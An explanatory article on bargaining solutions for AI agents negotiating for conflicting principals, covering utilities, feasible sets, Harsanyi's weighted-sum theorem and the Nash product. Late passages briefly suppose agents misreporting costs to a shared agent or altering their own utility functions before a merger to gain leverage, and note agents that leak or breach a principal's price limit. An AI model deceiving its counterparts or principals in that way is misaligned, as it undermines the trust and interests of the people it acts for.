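# Bargaining solutions for AI agents acting for conflicting principals

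## What is a bargaining problem between agents with different principals?

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. Employers and unions face one over wages, and so do states negotiating a treaty. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the subject its standard mathematical form. Some parties have recently begun to use AI agents to bargain for them. An AI agent here is a system built on a language model that talks and acts for a person, firm or state, which is called the agent's principal.

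Suppose Alice and Bob each run a firm, and the two firms could carry out a project together. Each has authorized an AI agent to settle the terms. Only three joint plans are practical, and the firms have the capacity for just one. The numbers below measure how much each side wants each outcome.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 |
| Plan B | 6 | 5 |
| Plan C | 0 | 8 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

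Alice likes A best and Bob likes C best. Both rank B second and prefer it to walking away. Each agent still has some reason to hold out for its principal's first choice, so B isn't the obvious answer. More information would not end the dispute, since neither side is wrong about anything.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "bargaining problem" only for cases where the principals share an interest in reaching some efficient outcome but have opposed interests over which one. Two agents that must choose the same file format, and don't care which, instead face what the paper calls a pure coordination problem, and they can fail only by misunderstanding each other.

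### Shared agents and separate agents

Delegation creates a separate problem, which economists call the principal-agent problem. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a potential mismatch between the interests of the agent and those of the principal who delegated the task. For example, an agent might reveal its principal's lowest acceptable price. The bargaining problem would remain even if every agent were perfectly loyal, because the conflict is between Alice and Bob.

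Alice and Bob might each have an agent. Products roughly like this are already on sale. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, mention Pine AI, whose agent phones companies to negotiate a customer's bills, and 11x.ai, which runs outbound sales calls for sales staff. The other party may be a person or another firm's software. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that in supply chains, once a firm has handed over authority, the agent's offers and acceptances determine the contract. Firms can also use agents in supplier relationships too small to be worth a human negotiator's time, and a systematic mistake then repeats across many contracts. Stastny and colleagues consider two companies that train their negotiating systems separately and deploy them without coordinating, so the systems first meet when there is already something to divide.

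Alternatively, Alice and Bob might share one agent. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a single assistant that serves several users, each with private information, a level of authority and their own preferences. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue, and rank settles the conflict. In the paper's general formula, the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the users' utilities, using weights supplied from outside and following hard rules about authority and access to information. Yang and colleagues set the weights in advance for their tests and leave the broader question of how to combine people's preferences to future work. Alice and Bob have no boss in common, so nobody is in a position to set their agent's weights.

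Deployed models already have more than one principal. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude lists three: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. But technical formats do not yet distinguish between several users. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had only one user role, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages in it, with names attached.

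Separate agents need each other's consent to adopt a plan, and each may know things the other does not. A shared agent can pick a plan itself, and it may have seen more of the facts than either principal. But a principal who expects to do worse with the shared agent than without it can stop using it, so consent matters there too, though less visibly. In both arrangements, the choice is among the same three plans, and the same two people disagree about them.

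### What the numbers mean

The numbers in the table are utilities. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Alice's utilities of 10, 6 and 0 rank the plans in the same order as 10, 9 and 0 would, so her ranking alone can't determine the size of the gaps. Theorists usually infer the gaps from choices between lotteries.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the method with three holiday destinations. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until the person doesn't mind which option they get. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. This step relies on valuing a lottery by its expected utility, which is the sum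 of each prize's utility times its probability.

Alice's 6 for plan B likewise means that she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Bob is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 62.5% chance of C and otherwise A, because 0.625 × 8 = 5. An agent could in principle recover all the numbers by asking its principal to compare plans with lotteries like these.

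The utility numbers therefore reflect attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union and bargaining over the tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that it may keep on imports from the Union. If the country's utility is *t*, a coin toss between tariffs of 0 and 1 is worth as much to it as a certain tariff of 1/2. If its utility is √*t*, the coin toss is worth only as much as a certain tariff of 1/4. The country ranks the tariffs the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from its attitude to risk.

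People do not always choose between lotteries as consistently as this requires. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices, so an agent whose principal makes them has at best an approximate utility function to work from.

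Even if a principal is perfectly consistent, their preferences over lotteries don't determine the zero point or unit of their utility function. If *u* represents someone's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. This doesn't matter for one person deciding alone, because every version of the function leads to the same choices.

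When two people's utilities are added, the plan with the highest total depends on the scale used for each person. In the table, plan B has the highest total, with 11 against 10 for A and 8 for C. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 10 doesn't change what he would choose in any situation, but the totals become 10 for A, 56 for B and 80 for C, so C comes first. Multiplying Alice's utilities by 10 instead puts A first with 100. The *Decision Theory* entry makes the same point with an example about holidays, in which two people would make the same choices, even between lotteries, although one is delighted by Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

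Nash removed half of this freedom by giving "no deal" the value zero for each party, as the table does. The unit is still arbitrary, so Alice's 10 for A and Bob's 8 for C are on separate scales, and we can't conclude from them that Alice wants A more than Bob wants C.

### The feasible set

Each outcome can be plotted as a point on a graph, with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. Plan A is at (10, 0), plan B is at (6, 5), and plan C is at (0, 8). The outcome if there is no deal is at (0, 0).

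The agents can also agree to choose between plans by lottery. A fair coin toss between B and C gives Alice an expected utility of 3 and Bob 6.5, halfway along the line from B to C. Other odds give the other points on that line. Since the agents can mix any of the outcomes, including no deal, they can reach every point in the four-sided area with corners (0, 0), (10, 0), (6, 5) and (0, 8). This area is the feasible set, which contains all the combinations of utilities that the parties can reach together, including by lottery.

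The set is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Kıbrıs's example is a couple who can't decide between the park and the movies on Sunday, so they toss a coin or let the weather decide. Convexity here depends on both sides accepting the draw as fair and abiding by the result. If they won't, Alice and Bob have only four isolated points, and results that rely on convexity may fail.

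Some feasible points are wasteful. A coin toss between A and C gives (5, 4), and plan B gives both Alice and Bob more than that. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no feasible alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes. Here it runs from (0, 8) through (6, 5) to (10, 0), with a bend at B. For every 2 points that Alice gains, Bob loses 1 between C and B and 2.5 between B and A. These rates depend on the arbitrary units, but the bend would remain under any change of units.

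The last component of a bargaining problem is the disagreement point, the pair of utilities the parties get if they reach no deal. Kıbrıs points out that each party can bring about disagreement alone by refusing, whereas any agreement needs everyone's consent.

Agents that make no deal can still pursue their own aims. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models cooperation between distant agents that cannot communicate. In one example, a different Alice and Bob have 10 and 5 units of resources, which each can spend on their own aims or the other's. Alice's utility is the total spent on Alice's aims. Bob's aims have diminishing returns, and Bob gains √(2*x*) when either agent spends *x* units on them. If both spend only on their own aims, Alice has a utility of 10 and Bob has √10, or about 3.2. If Alice instead spends 2 units on Bob's aims and Bob spends 2.5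 on Alice's, Alice has 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 and Bob has √4 + √5, or about 4.2. Both are better off with the same total resources.

### What a solution has to do

An agreement is individually rational if it leaves no party worse off than at the disagreement point. In terms of money, this condition is a reservation price. In Li and Shi's used-car example, the seller tells the agent not to accept less than $12,000. If the seller meant that limit seriously, an agent that settles for $11,500 leaves the seller worse off than keeping the car would. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* counts accepting such a deal among the ways an agent can destroy value.

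Individual rationality excludes nothing in the three-option example, since no outcome gives either side less than 0. Even plan A passes, although Bob gains nothing from it and has no particular reason to sign. Suppose Bob's firm had another customer waiting, so that failing to reach a deal was worth 3 to Bob. Plan A would then be excluded, as would every lottery between plans A and B that gives plan B less than a 60% chance. The acceptable part of the frontier would run only from (0, 8) to (7.6, 3).

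Pareto optimality and individual rationality still leave infinitely many points. They rule out wasteful deals and deals that leave a party worse off than no deal, but they don't settle the choice between B and C, which gives Bob everything, or between B and any of the lotteries on either side of it. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point. In Treutlein's notation, it is a function μ that takes a feasible set *F* and a disagreement point *d* and returns a point μ(*F*, *d*) in *F*. The best known is Nash's, which picks the point with the largest product of the parties' gains over no deal.

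Nash meant such a rule to describe what rational bargainers should expect to get, and Kıbrıs contrasts this with the view of a rule as a recommendation, like an arbitrator's. Someone designing a shared agent needs the recommendation. Someone whose agent will bargain with a stranger's agent also needs to know what the stranger will accept, and a rule that is fair in theory may predict that poorly.

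The definition also leaves out what a negotiation is about. Two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point get the same answer, and critics of the theory have objected to this. If plan A saved Alice's firm from bankruptcy in one case and paid for a nicer office in the other, the rule would treat the cases the same unless the difference showed up in the utilities. Nash also assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences. The second assumption fits poorly with agents like those in Li and Shi's study, which are instructed to keep their principal's limits secret.

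Much of the literature also assumes that utility is transferable, comparable, or both. Utility is transferable if the parties can pay each other in something they all value linearly, as people roughly do with modest sums of money. It is comparable if there is a meaningful common scale for weighing one party's gain against another's loss. Many familiar results depend on these assumptions. For instance, the utilitarian rule of choosing the largest total needs a common unit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, and Nash's remark that bargainers who can use money end up with equal profits holds only while each of them values money linearly. Alice and Bob, as described so far, have no way to pay each other and no common unit.

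## Why can there be no weighted sum of utilities that both sides accept?

Suppose Alice and Bob share one agent that must choose for both of them. The simplest instruction, called linear aggregation, is to multiply each person's utility by its own weight, add the results, and pick the plan with the highest total. Yang and colleagues' general formula for assistants with several users works this way, and a theorem from 1955 seems to show that a rational shared agent must use it. But in some ordinary negotiations, such as dividing a sum of money, almost any weights give one side everything. The only exception leaves the agent indifferent among all possible divisions, which doesn't settle the dispute.

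### Harsanyi's theorem

The 1955 theorem is due to the economist John Harsanyi. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it as a theorem about moral judgment, but the mathematics applies to any agent that has to rank outcomes on behalf of several people. It has three premises:

- Each principal's preferences over lotteries follow expected utility theory.
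- The shared agent's preferences over lotteries follow it too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for every principal, the agent ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for some principal, the agent ranks it higher. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this condition Ex-Ante Pareto.

Preferences follow expected utility theory if they meet four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences never form a cycle. No prize is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two lotteries doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers. Some critics of the theorem reject this last axiom, which is called independence.

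Harsanyi concludes that there are fixed positive weights such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. Pivato gives a condensed version for any set of two or more alternatives in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*.

The three-option example shows where the sum comes from. Let the agent's utility be 0 for no deal, *a* for plan A and *c* for plan C. A coin toss between plan B and no deal gives Alice an expected utility of 3 and Bob 2.5. A lottery with a 30% chance of A, a 31.25% chance of C and otherwise no deal gives them the same expected utilities, because 0.3 × 10 = 3 and 0.3125 × 8 = 2.5. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between the two lotteries, so the agent must be indifferent too. Since the agent also values lotteries by their expected utility, half its utility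 for B must equal 0.3*a* + 0.3125*c*. Its utility for B is therefore 0.6*a* + 0.625*c*.

If we write α for *a*/10 and β for *c*/8, the agent's utilities for the three plans are 10α, 6α + 5β and 8β. These are Alice's utilities times α plus Bob's times β. Both weights are positive because A is better than no deal for Alice and no worse for Bob, while C is better than no deal for Bob and no worse for Alice. To derive the sum, we needed only the weaker rule that the agent is indifferent whenever all the principals are. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also derives a weighted sum from this rule.

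Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof uses a similar comparison. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether two people both get a fruit they like or both get a coconut, which they like least. In the other, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like and which gets a coconut. Each person has the same chances either way, so the agent has to treat the lotteries as equally good. An agent that preferred the first lottery because it gives Alice and Bob good or bad outcomes together would already violate the premises.

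Slightly relaxing the Pareto premise makes little difference. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that if a group's utility function violates the Pareto conditions by at most some amount, it differs from some weighted sum by at most half that amount.

### Reading the weights off the frontier

If the feasible set is convex, every Pareto-optimal point maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities for some pair of nonnegative weights. This geometric fact is easy to confuse with Harsanyi's theorem. Nisan (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, uses it to argue that someone torn between several values has reason to start maximizing a weighted sum of them. Unlike Harsanyi, Nisan doesn't assume that the person's overall preferences already follow expected utility theory.

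A graph of Alice's and Bob's utilities shows why the fact holds. The points that are better for both people than a given Pareto-optimal point lie above it and to its right, and none of these points is feasible. This region and the feasible set are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line separates them. The line passes through the Pareto-optimal point, and the entire feasible set lies on or below it. The weights are the numbers that keep the weighted sum constant along that line.

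The slope of the frontier therefore determines the weights. If Bob loses half a unit for each unit Alice gains, Alice's weight must be half Bob's. *In the Pareto-optimised crowd, be sure to know your place* (Armstrong, 2011) gives an example in which a unit for the second player counts for two thirds of a unit for the first. The best point is (1, 2.5), where the frontier trades 2 units for the first player against 3 for the second.

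In the three-option example, let *w* be Alice's weight and 1 − *w* Bob's. Plan A then scores 10*w*, plan B scores 5 + *w*, and plan C scores 8 − 8*w*. Plan B wins whenever *w* is between 1/3 and 5/9. A range of weights selects it because the frontier bends there, so if Alice and Bob both want plan B, they can easily find weights that produce it. A lottery between B and C, however, is optimal only at *w* = 1/3, and at that weight every such lottery ties with B and C.

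Without lotteries, a Pareto optimal plan may not maximize any weighted sum of the two sides' utilities. Suppose plan B gave each side only 4, and Alice and Bob refused to draw lots. B would still be Pareto optimal, because neither A nor C is better for both. But B would score 4 whatever the weights, while the better of A and C always scores at least about 4.4. That minimum occurs at *w* = 4/9, where A and C tie.

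The geometric fact gives weights for a deal that somebody has already picked, while Harsanyi's theorem is about an agent that applies one set of weights to every choice it faces.

### Splitting $100

Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to divide and both value money linearly, so each dollar is worth 1 on each side's scale. If Alice gets *x* dollars, the weighted sum is

*wx* + (1 − *w*)(100 − *x*) = 100(1 − *w*) + (2*w* − 1)*x*.

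If *w* is above 1/2, the weighted sum rises with every dollar that goes to Alice, so the agent gives her all $100. If *w* is below 1/2, Bob gets everything. At exactly 1/2, every division scores 50. No weight makes an even split, or any other split, the agent's favorite. Measuring Bob's utility in units of 50 cents would move the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3, but on either side of it the agent would still give everything to one person. This happens because the frontier is a straight line, so every point between its ends has the same slope and therefore the same weights.

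Equal weights allow the agent to split the money evenly, but they also allow any other division, because every division has the same total. If a friend of Alice's adds one cent on condition that Alice gets the whole pot, giving her everything has the highest total, so the agent does that.

A prize that can't be divided leads to the same result. Suppose only one firm can use a machine, and each firm's utility is 1 if it gets the machine and 0 if it doesn't. A lottery that gives Alice the machine with probability *p* scores *wp* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*). The agent gives the machine to one firm for certain if the weights are unequal, and is indifferent between tossing a fair coin and handing the machine to Alice if they are equal. An agent that maximizes expected utility can never prefer a lottery to all of its prizes, because it values the lottery at the average value of those prizes, weighted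 by their probabilities.

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, argued that two rational AIs may be unable to merge voluntarily into a rational one. In his example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other wants to turn it into staples. Each has a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its preferred item, and 0 otherwise. Splitting the universe in half would leave both with nothing, as could a destructive war, so both have a lot to gain from a deal. But a merged AI that added the two utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the chances were 90% for paperclips and 89% for staples, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. It might accept a gamble that gave each side roughly even odds of getting its way, but no weighted sum ranks such a gamble above both pursuing only paperclips and pursuing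 only staples.

People draw opposite conclusions from cases like these. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considers an AI that would act on humanity's considered wishes, and recommends keeping the axioms and giving up the intuition that such an AI should also value equality. Some critics of linear aggregation treat Harsanyi's theorem as an impossibility result. A shared agent that maximizes expected utility and satisfies the Pareto condition must maximize a weighted sum, but on a flat frontier no weights would be acceptable to both parties. These critics conclude that an agent formed by voluntary agreement shouldn't have to maximize expected utility.

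The critics' argument doesn't depend on money. If Alice and Bob each have a utility that is linear in cake, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities will either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent to how it is divided. They may want their joint agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum can't include fairness unless one of them already values it.

### When the frontier curves

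The $100 case comes out differently if each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of the dollars it receives, and let *s* be Alice's share of the money. The agent shifts money toward Alice until another dollar would add as much to her term of the sum as it takes from Bob's, which happens when *w*/√*s* = (1 − *w*)/√(1 − *s*). Solving for Alice's share gives

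*s* = *w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²).

| Weight on Alice | Alice's dollars, linear utilities | Alice's dollars, square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 30.77 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 48.00 |
| 0.50 | any amount | 50.00 |
| 0.51 | 100 | 52.00 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 69.23 |

With square roots, the frontier is a quarter circle, and its slope is different at every point. Every division is therefore the single best one for some weight, so if Alice and Bob can agree on a division, they can also agree on weights. A small change in the weights makes a small change in the division. At either end of the frontier, as Armstrong remarks about frontiers of this shape, the player who gets nothing must have a weight of zero.

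*Total utilitarianism is fine* rejects the complaint about flat frontiers, arguing that our intuitions about sharing come from a world in which people have diminishing returns, so it is a mistake to apply them to an imaginary world without diminishing returns. If Alice and Bob really favor a fair outcome, the utility functions written down for them are wrong.

This objection is reasonable when large sums of money are at stake, but people and firms value modest sums roughly linearly. Diminishing returns also don't curve the frontier in the machine example. When there are only two efficient outcomes, the rest of the frontier consists of lotteries between them. That stretch is straight whatever the principals' attitudes to risk, because a principal's utility for a lottery is by construction its expected utility. The frontier in the three-option example has two such stretches, one on each side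 of plan B.

Another point in the same post is harder to dismiss. A principal whose utility is linear in money doesn't mind gambling with it. If Alice and Bob really have such utilities, each considers a coin toss for the whole $100 exactly as good as a certain $50.

### Bargaining first and adding afterwards

Defenders of linear aggregation use that coin toss in their main reply. Alice and Bob can bargain first, by whatever method they like, and then create the weighted-sum agent. If their deal is efficient, it maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights. If the frontier curves or bends at the deal, they give the agent those weights. If the frontier is flat there, they toss a coin to decide which agent to create. In the $100 case, they could create an agent that maximizes only Alice's utility on heads and one that maximizes only Bob's on tails. Each side then expects $50, and a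 biased coin can produce any other split in expectation. Dai's two AIs could use the same method if they both trusted the coin.

A flat stretch of the frontier can join smoothly onto a curved one, and then the weights that support the flat stretch's endpoint also support every other point on it. The parties then need a rule for ties, such as choosing the outcome that is best for Alice among those with the highest weighted sum.

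The reply works for a single decision with a trusted coin, but the weighted sum then adds little. In the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, Wei Dai compared two ways to build a shared agent. The first is to compute the frontier, choose a deal using a bargaining rule, convert the slope at that point into weights, and build an agent that finds the same deal again by maximizing the weighted sum. The second is to build an agent that applies the bargaining rule directly. Dai saw no reason to prefer the first. A commenter defending Nisan's theorem replied that it shows only that suitable weights exist, not how to choose them.

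The coin toss also has to happen before the shared agent exists. Harsanyi's theorem describes an agent that maximizes one weighted sum of the two sides' utilities, and such an agent would never prefer the toss to both of its possible results.

Defenders can add that exact ties are rare in practice and that winner-take-all agents can be good for both sides. Suppose a shared agent spends $100 on cakes. One principal's favorite cake costs $1 and the other's costs $1.25, but when they make their deal, each is equally likely to end up with the cheaper favorite. Splitting the budget evenly buys 50 cakes for one and 40 for the other, so each expects 45. An agent with equal weights buys 100 of the cheaper cake and leaves the other principal with nothing. Each principal then expects 50 cakes, so both should prefer this agent when they make the deal.

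Critics answer that this holds only when the bargaining is idealized. Each principal has an incentive to misreport what its cake costs. A principal who learns that it will get no cake, or who loses a coin toss, has a strong incentive to abandon the deal. Outsiders can also exploit the agent. If an ally of Alice's offers pies at a lower price on condition that Alice eats them, the agent spends Bob's share of the budget on pies for Alice. Any two firms sharing an agent would have to solve these problems, though defenders of expected utility may regard them as practical details.

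The two sides might try to rule out cheating by building the new agent together. Each would watch the construction, and the old agents would then hand over their resources and shut down. Building the new agent is easiest when each old agent's source code contains an explicit utility function, since the builders can combine the two. A neural network contains no utility function that they could simply copy out. Even an agent with an explicit utility function might gain by altering it before the merger, for example so that it really would be furious at getting no cake. Future AIs may find ways to verify each other's internals, which would make such deals much easier.

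### Weights fixed in advance

Alice and Bob can bargain first only if they know what they are bargaining over, but a shared agent will often face choices that nobody foresaw when its weights were set.

Suppose a second project comes up next year, and Bob cares about it only a fifth as much as the first. Plan D gives Alice 10 and Bob 0, plan E gives them 6 and 1, and plan F gives them 0 and 1.6. The compromise, plan E, has the highest weighted sum only if Alice's weight is between 1/11 and 1/5. Plan B had the highest sum only with a weight between 1/3 and 5/9. So no single weight selects both compromises, and any weight that makes the agent choose B this year makes it choose D next year, which gives Bob nothing. Dai made the general point in the same comments that a rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal deal may need different weights for different sets of options, in which case no single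 weighted sum can reproduce its choices.

Nisan replied that the weights can be fixed if the parties have a prior, meaning a probability for each set of options that might come up. They can then compare whole policies. If Alice and Bob know that both projects are coming, choosing B and E gives them totals of 12 and 6. A package that gives Alice plan D next year and tosses a coin between B and C this year raises their expected totals to 13 and 6.5. Both gain because Alice gets her way on the project that Bob cares less about. The package also maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights of 1/3 and 2/3.

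Armstrong therefore recommends that players settle the weights before they know what game they will play. He extends the argument to three players who deal with each other in pairs, each pair with its own weights. If the frontiers are smooth and have no flat parts, the overall result is Pareto optimal only if the weights fit together like exchange rates, so that converting pounds to dollars, dollars to euros and euros back to pounds returns the original amount.

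These are real advantages, but Bob has to accept plan D when the time comes. Alice and Bob also have to agree on how likely each project is. Likewise, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, an agent with several principals maximizes a fixed weighted sum only if the principals have a common prior.

The weights could also change with the options, as they do in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Plans A and C are what that paper calls polar alternatives, since each is best for one side and worst for the other. If the agent has to treat A and C as equally good, Alice's weight is 4/9 and plan B wins. Treating D and F as equally good gives her a weight of about 0.14, and plan E wins. The agent then compromises on both projects but forgoes the better package. This method also can't choose how to divide the $100, because treating the two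 extremes as equally good makes every division a tie.

A weighted sum also doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so it can't guarantee individual rationality. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get $20 elsewhere. With linear utilities, any weight above 1/2 on Alice's utility still leaves Bob with nothing, which is worse for him than walking away. If they added a rule that nobody may receive less than their outside option, the agent would give Alice $80 and Bob $20, and Bob would gain nothing from the deal.

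With square-root utilities, any weight between 1/3 and 2/3 leaves both sides with at least $20, but the range of weights both would accept depends on what each could get elsewhere. If they agree on a weight of 0.6 for Alice, Bob receives $30.77. If another customer later offers him $40, the agent will still give him $30.77, so he will do better to leave.

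## How does the Nash product choose a deal?

A shared agent can do without fixed weights if it multiplies the two sides' gains instead of adding their utilities. A side's gain is its utility from an outcome minus its utility from having no deal. If *F* is the feasible set and (*d*₁, *d*₂) is the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is the point (*u*₁, *u*₂) in *F* with the largest value of

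(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

The agent considers only points that leave neither side worse off than no deal, because two losses would also multiply to a positive number. In the three-option example, no deal is worth 0 to both sides, so each side's gain from a deal equals its utility.

| Outcome | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B | 6 | 5 | 30 |
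| Plan C | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 8 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Coin toss between B and C | 3 | 6.5 | 19.5 |

Plan B has the highest Nash product, and no lottery beats it. Starting from B, adding enough chance of A to raise Alice's gain by 1% would cut Bob's by 1.5%. Adding enough chance of C to raise Bob's gain by 1% would cut Alice's by about 1.7%. At the Nash solution, no small change raises one side's gain by a larger percentage than it cuts the other's.

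The product also works in the cases where the weighted sum failed. If Alice gets *x* of the $100, the product is *x*(100 − *x*), which is largest at an even split. If only one firm can have the machine and Alice gets it with probability *p*, the product is *p*(1 − *p*), so the agent strictly prefers a fair coin toss to giving the machine to either firm.

Unlike a weighted sum, the product depends on what each side could get elsewhere. If Bob has another customer worth 3 to him, plan B's product falls to 6 × (5 − 3) = 12. A lottery with a 5/6 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C gives Alice 5 and Bob 5.5. Its product is 5 × (5.5 − 3) = 12.5, so the lottery becomes the solution.

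### Four axioms

Nash did not simply propose the product. He listed conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that only this rule meets them. Textbooks usually give four:

- **Pareto optimality.** No feasible outcome is better for both sides than the chosen one.
- **Symmetry.** If exchanging the two sides' positions would leave the bargaining problem unchanged, both get the same utility.
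- **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero point or unit of either side's utility function doesn't change which outcome the rule picks.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some options disappear but the chosen outcome and the disagreement point remain, the rule still picks the same outcome.

Nash's paper lists only three of these as numbered conditions on the solution. Scale invariance comes from how he defines utility functions, whose units are arbitrary. He interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill.

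Nash defended the fourth axiom by imagining two rational people who would agree on a certain deal if they had a large set of options. They should also be willing to promise each other to ignore some of the other options, since that commits them to less than the deal does. The promise leaves them with a smaller set of options, from which they should choose the same deal. Critics reply that losing options can change the balance of bargaining power. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura, 2025) starts from this objection.

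### The proof

Nash's proof is short, and the three-option example is enough to follow it.

1. **Find the point with the largest product.** There can be only one in a convex set. If two different points tied, the point halfway between them would have a larger product. For example, (2, 6) and (6, 2) both give 12, but (4, 4) gives 16. In the example, the best point is plan B.
2. **Rescale.** Divide Alice's utilities by 6 and Bob's by 5. Plan B moves to (1, 1), plan A to about (1.67, 0), and plan C to (0, 1.6). By scale invariance, this can't affect which plan the rule picks.
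3. **Draw the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2.** It passes through (1, 1), and no feasible point lies above it. If one did, a short step from (1, 1) toward that point would add more to one side than it took from the other. Near (1, 1), such a step raises the product above 1, which contradicts step 1.
4. **Enlarge the set.** The triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) contains the whole rescaled feasible set. It is symmetric, so the rule must give both sides the same utility in it. By Pareto optimality, that point must be (1, 1). (Nash used a large square with one side on the line, which also covers sets that extend below zero.)
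5. **Shrink it again.** The real feasible set is part of the triangle and still contains (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule picks (1, 1) there too, and that point is plan B.

In the original units, the triangle's outer corners are at (12, 0) and (0, 10). The proof therefore relies on what Alice and Bob would do if one imaginary plan gave her 12 and another gave him 10. Anyone who thinks that removing those plans should affect the result will reject the last step.

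The Nash product satisfies all four axioms. For instance, multiplying Bob's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so plan B still has the highest product. The same change moved the highest simple total from plan B to plan C.

### Weights as an output of the bargain

Steps 2 and 3 also connect the product to linear aggregation. After the rescaling, plan B has the highest sum of utilities with equal weights. In the original units, B maximizes a weighted sum with weights of 1/6 for Alice and 1/5 for Bob. B scores 2, A about 1.67, and C 1.6. In general, the Nash solution maximizes the weighted sum in which each side's weight is 1 divided by its gain under that solution.

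Nobody can use these weights to find the deal, because they depend on the gains at the solution. If we scale them to add up to 1, Alice's weight is 5/11 this year. In next year's project, plan E has a product of 6 × 1 = 6, while D and F have products of 0, so the Nash rule picks E and Alice's weight is 1/7. The rule picks a compromise in both years because the weights change with the options.

Maximizing the Nash product can lead to different plans depending on whether the agents negotiate over projects separately or together. When Alice and Bob take the projects one at a time, the solutions are the compromises, plans B and E. If they negotiate over both together, B and E have a product of 12 × 6 = 72. The Nash solution of the combined problem is instead plan D next year and a coin toss between B and C this year, which has a product of 13 × 6.5 = 84.5.

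Nash's own example shows what the weights do. Bill and Jack own nine things between them and can only barter. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, so the total would rise from 17 to 18 but the product would fall to 56. The matching weights make one unit for Jack count as much as 2.4 units for Bill, because 2.4 is the ratio of Bill's gain to Jack's in the solution.

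### Unequal weights

Sometimes the parties want one side to count for more, perhaps because it contributes more to a joint venture. They can drop symmetry and maximize

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^ψ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1 − ψ),

where ψ is Alice's weight, between 0 and 1. This is a weighted geometric mean of the gains. Taking logarithms doesn't change which point comes first, so the rule is equivalent to maximizing

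ψ ln(*u*₁ − *d*₁) + (1 − ψ) ln(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

when both gains are positive. Equal weights give the ordinary Nash solution.

Suppose Alice and Bob divide $100 that both value linearly, and Alice's weight is ψ. If neither has an outside offer, Alice gets 100ψ dollars. A weight of 0.51 therefore gives her $51, whereas linear aggregation would give her all $100. If both could get $20 elsewhere, each first receives $20, and they divide the remaining $60 in proportion to their weights. With a weight of 0.6, Alice gets $56 and Bob gets $44. If Bob's outside offer rises to $40 before they settle, the same weights give him $56, so he still does better by staying.

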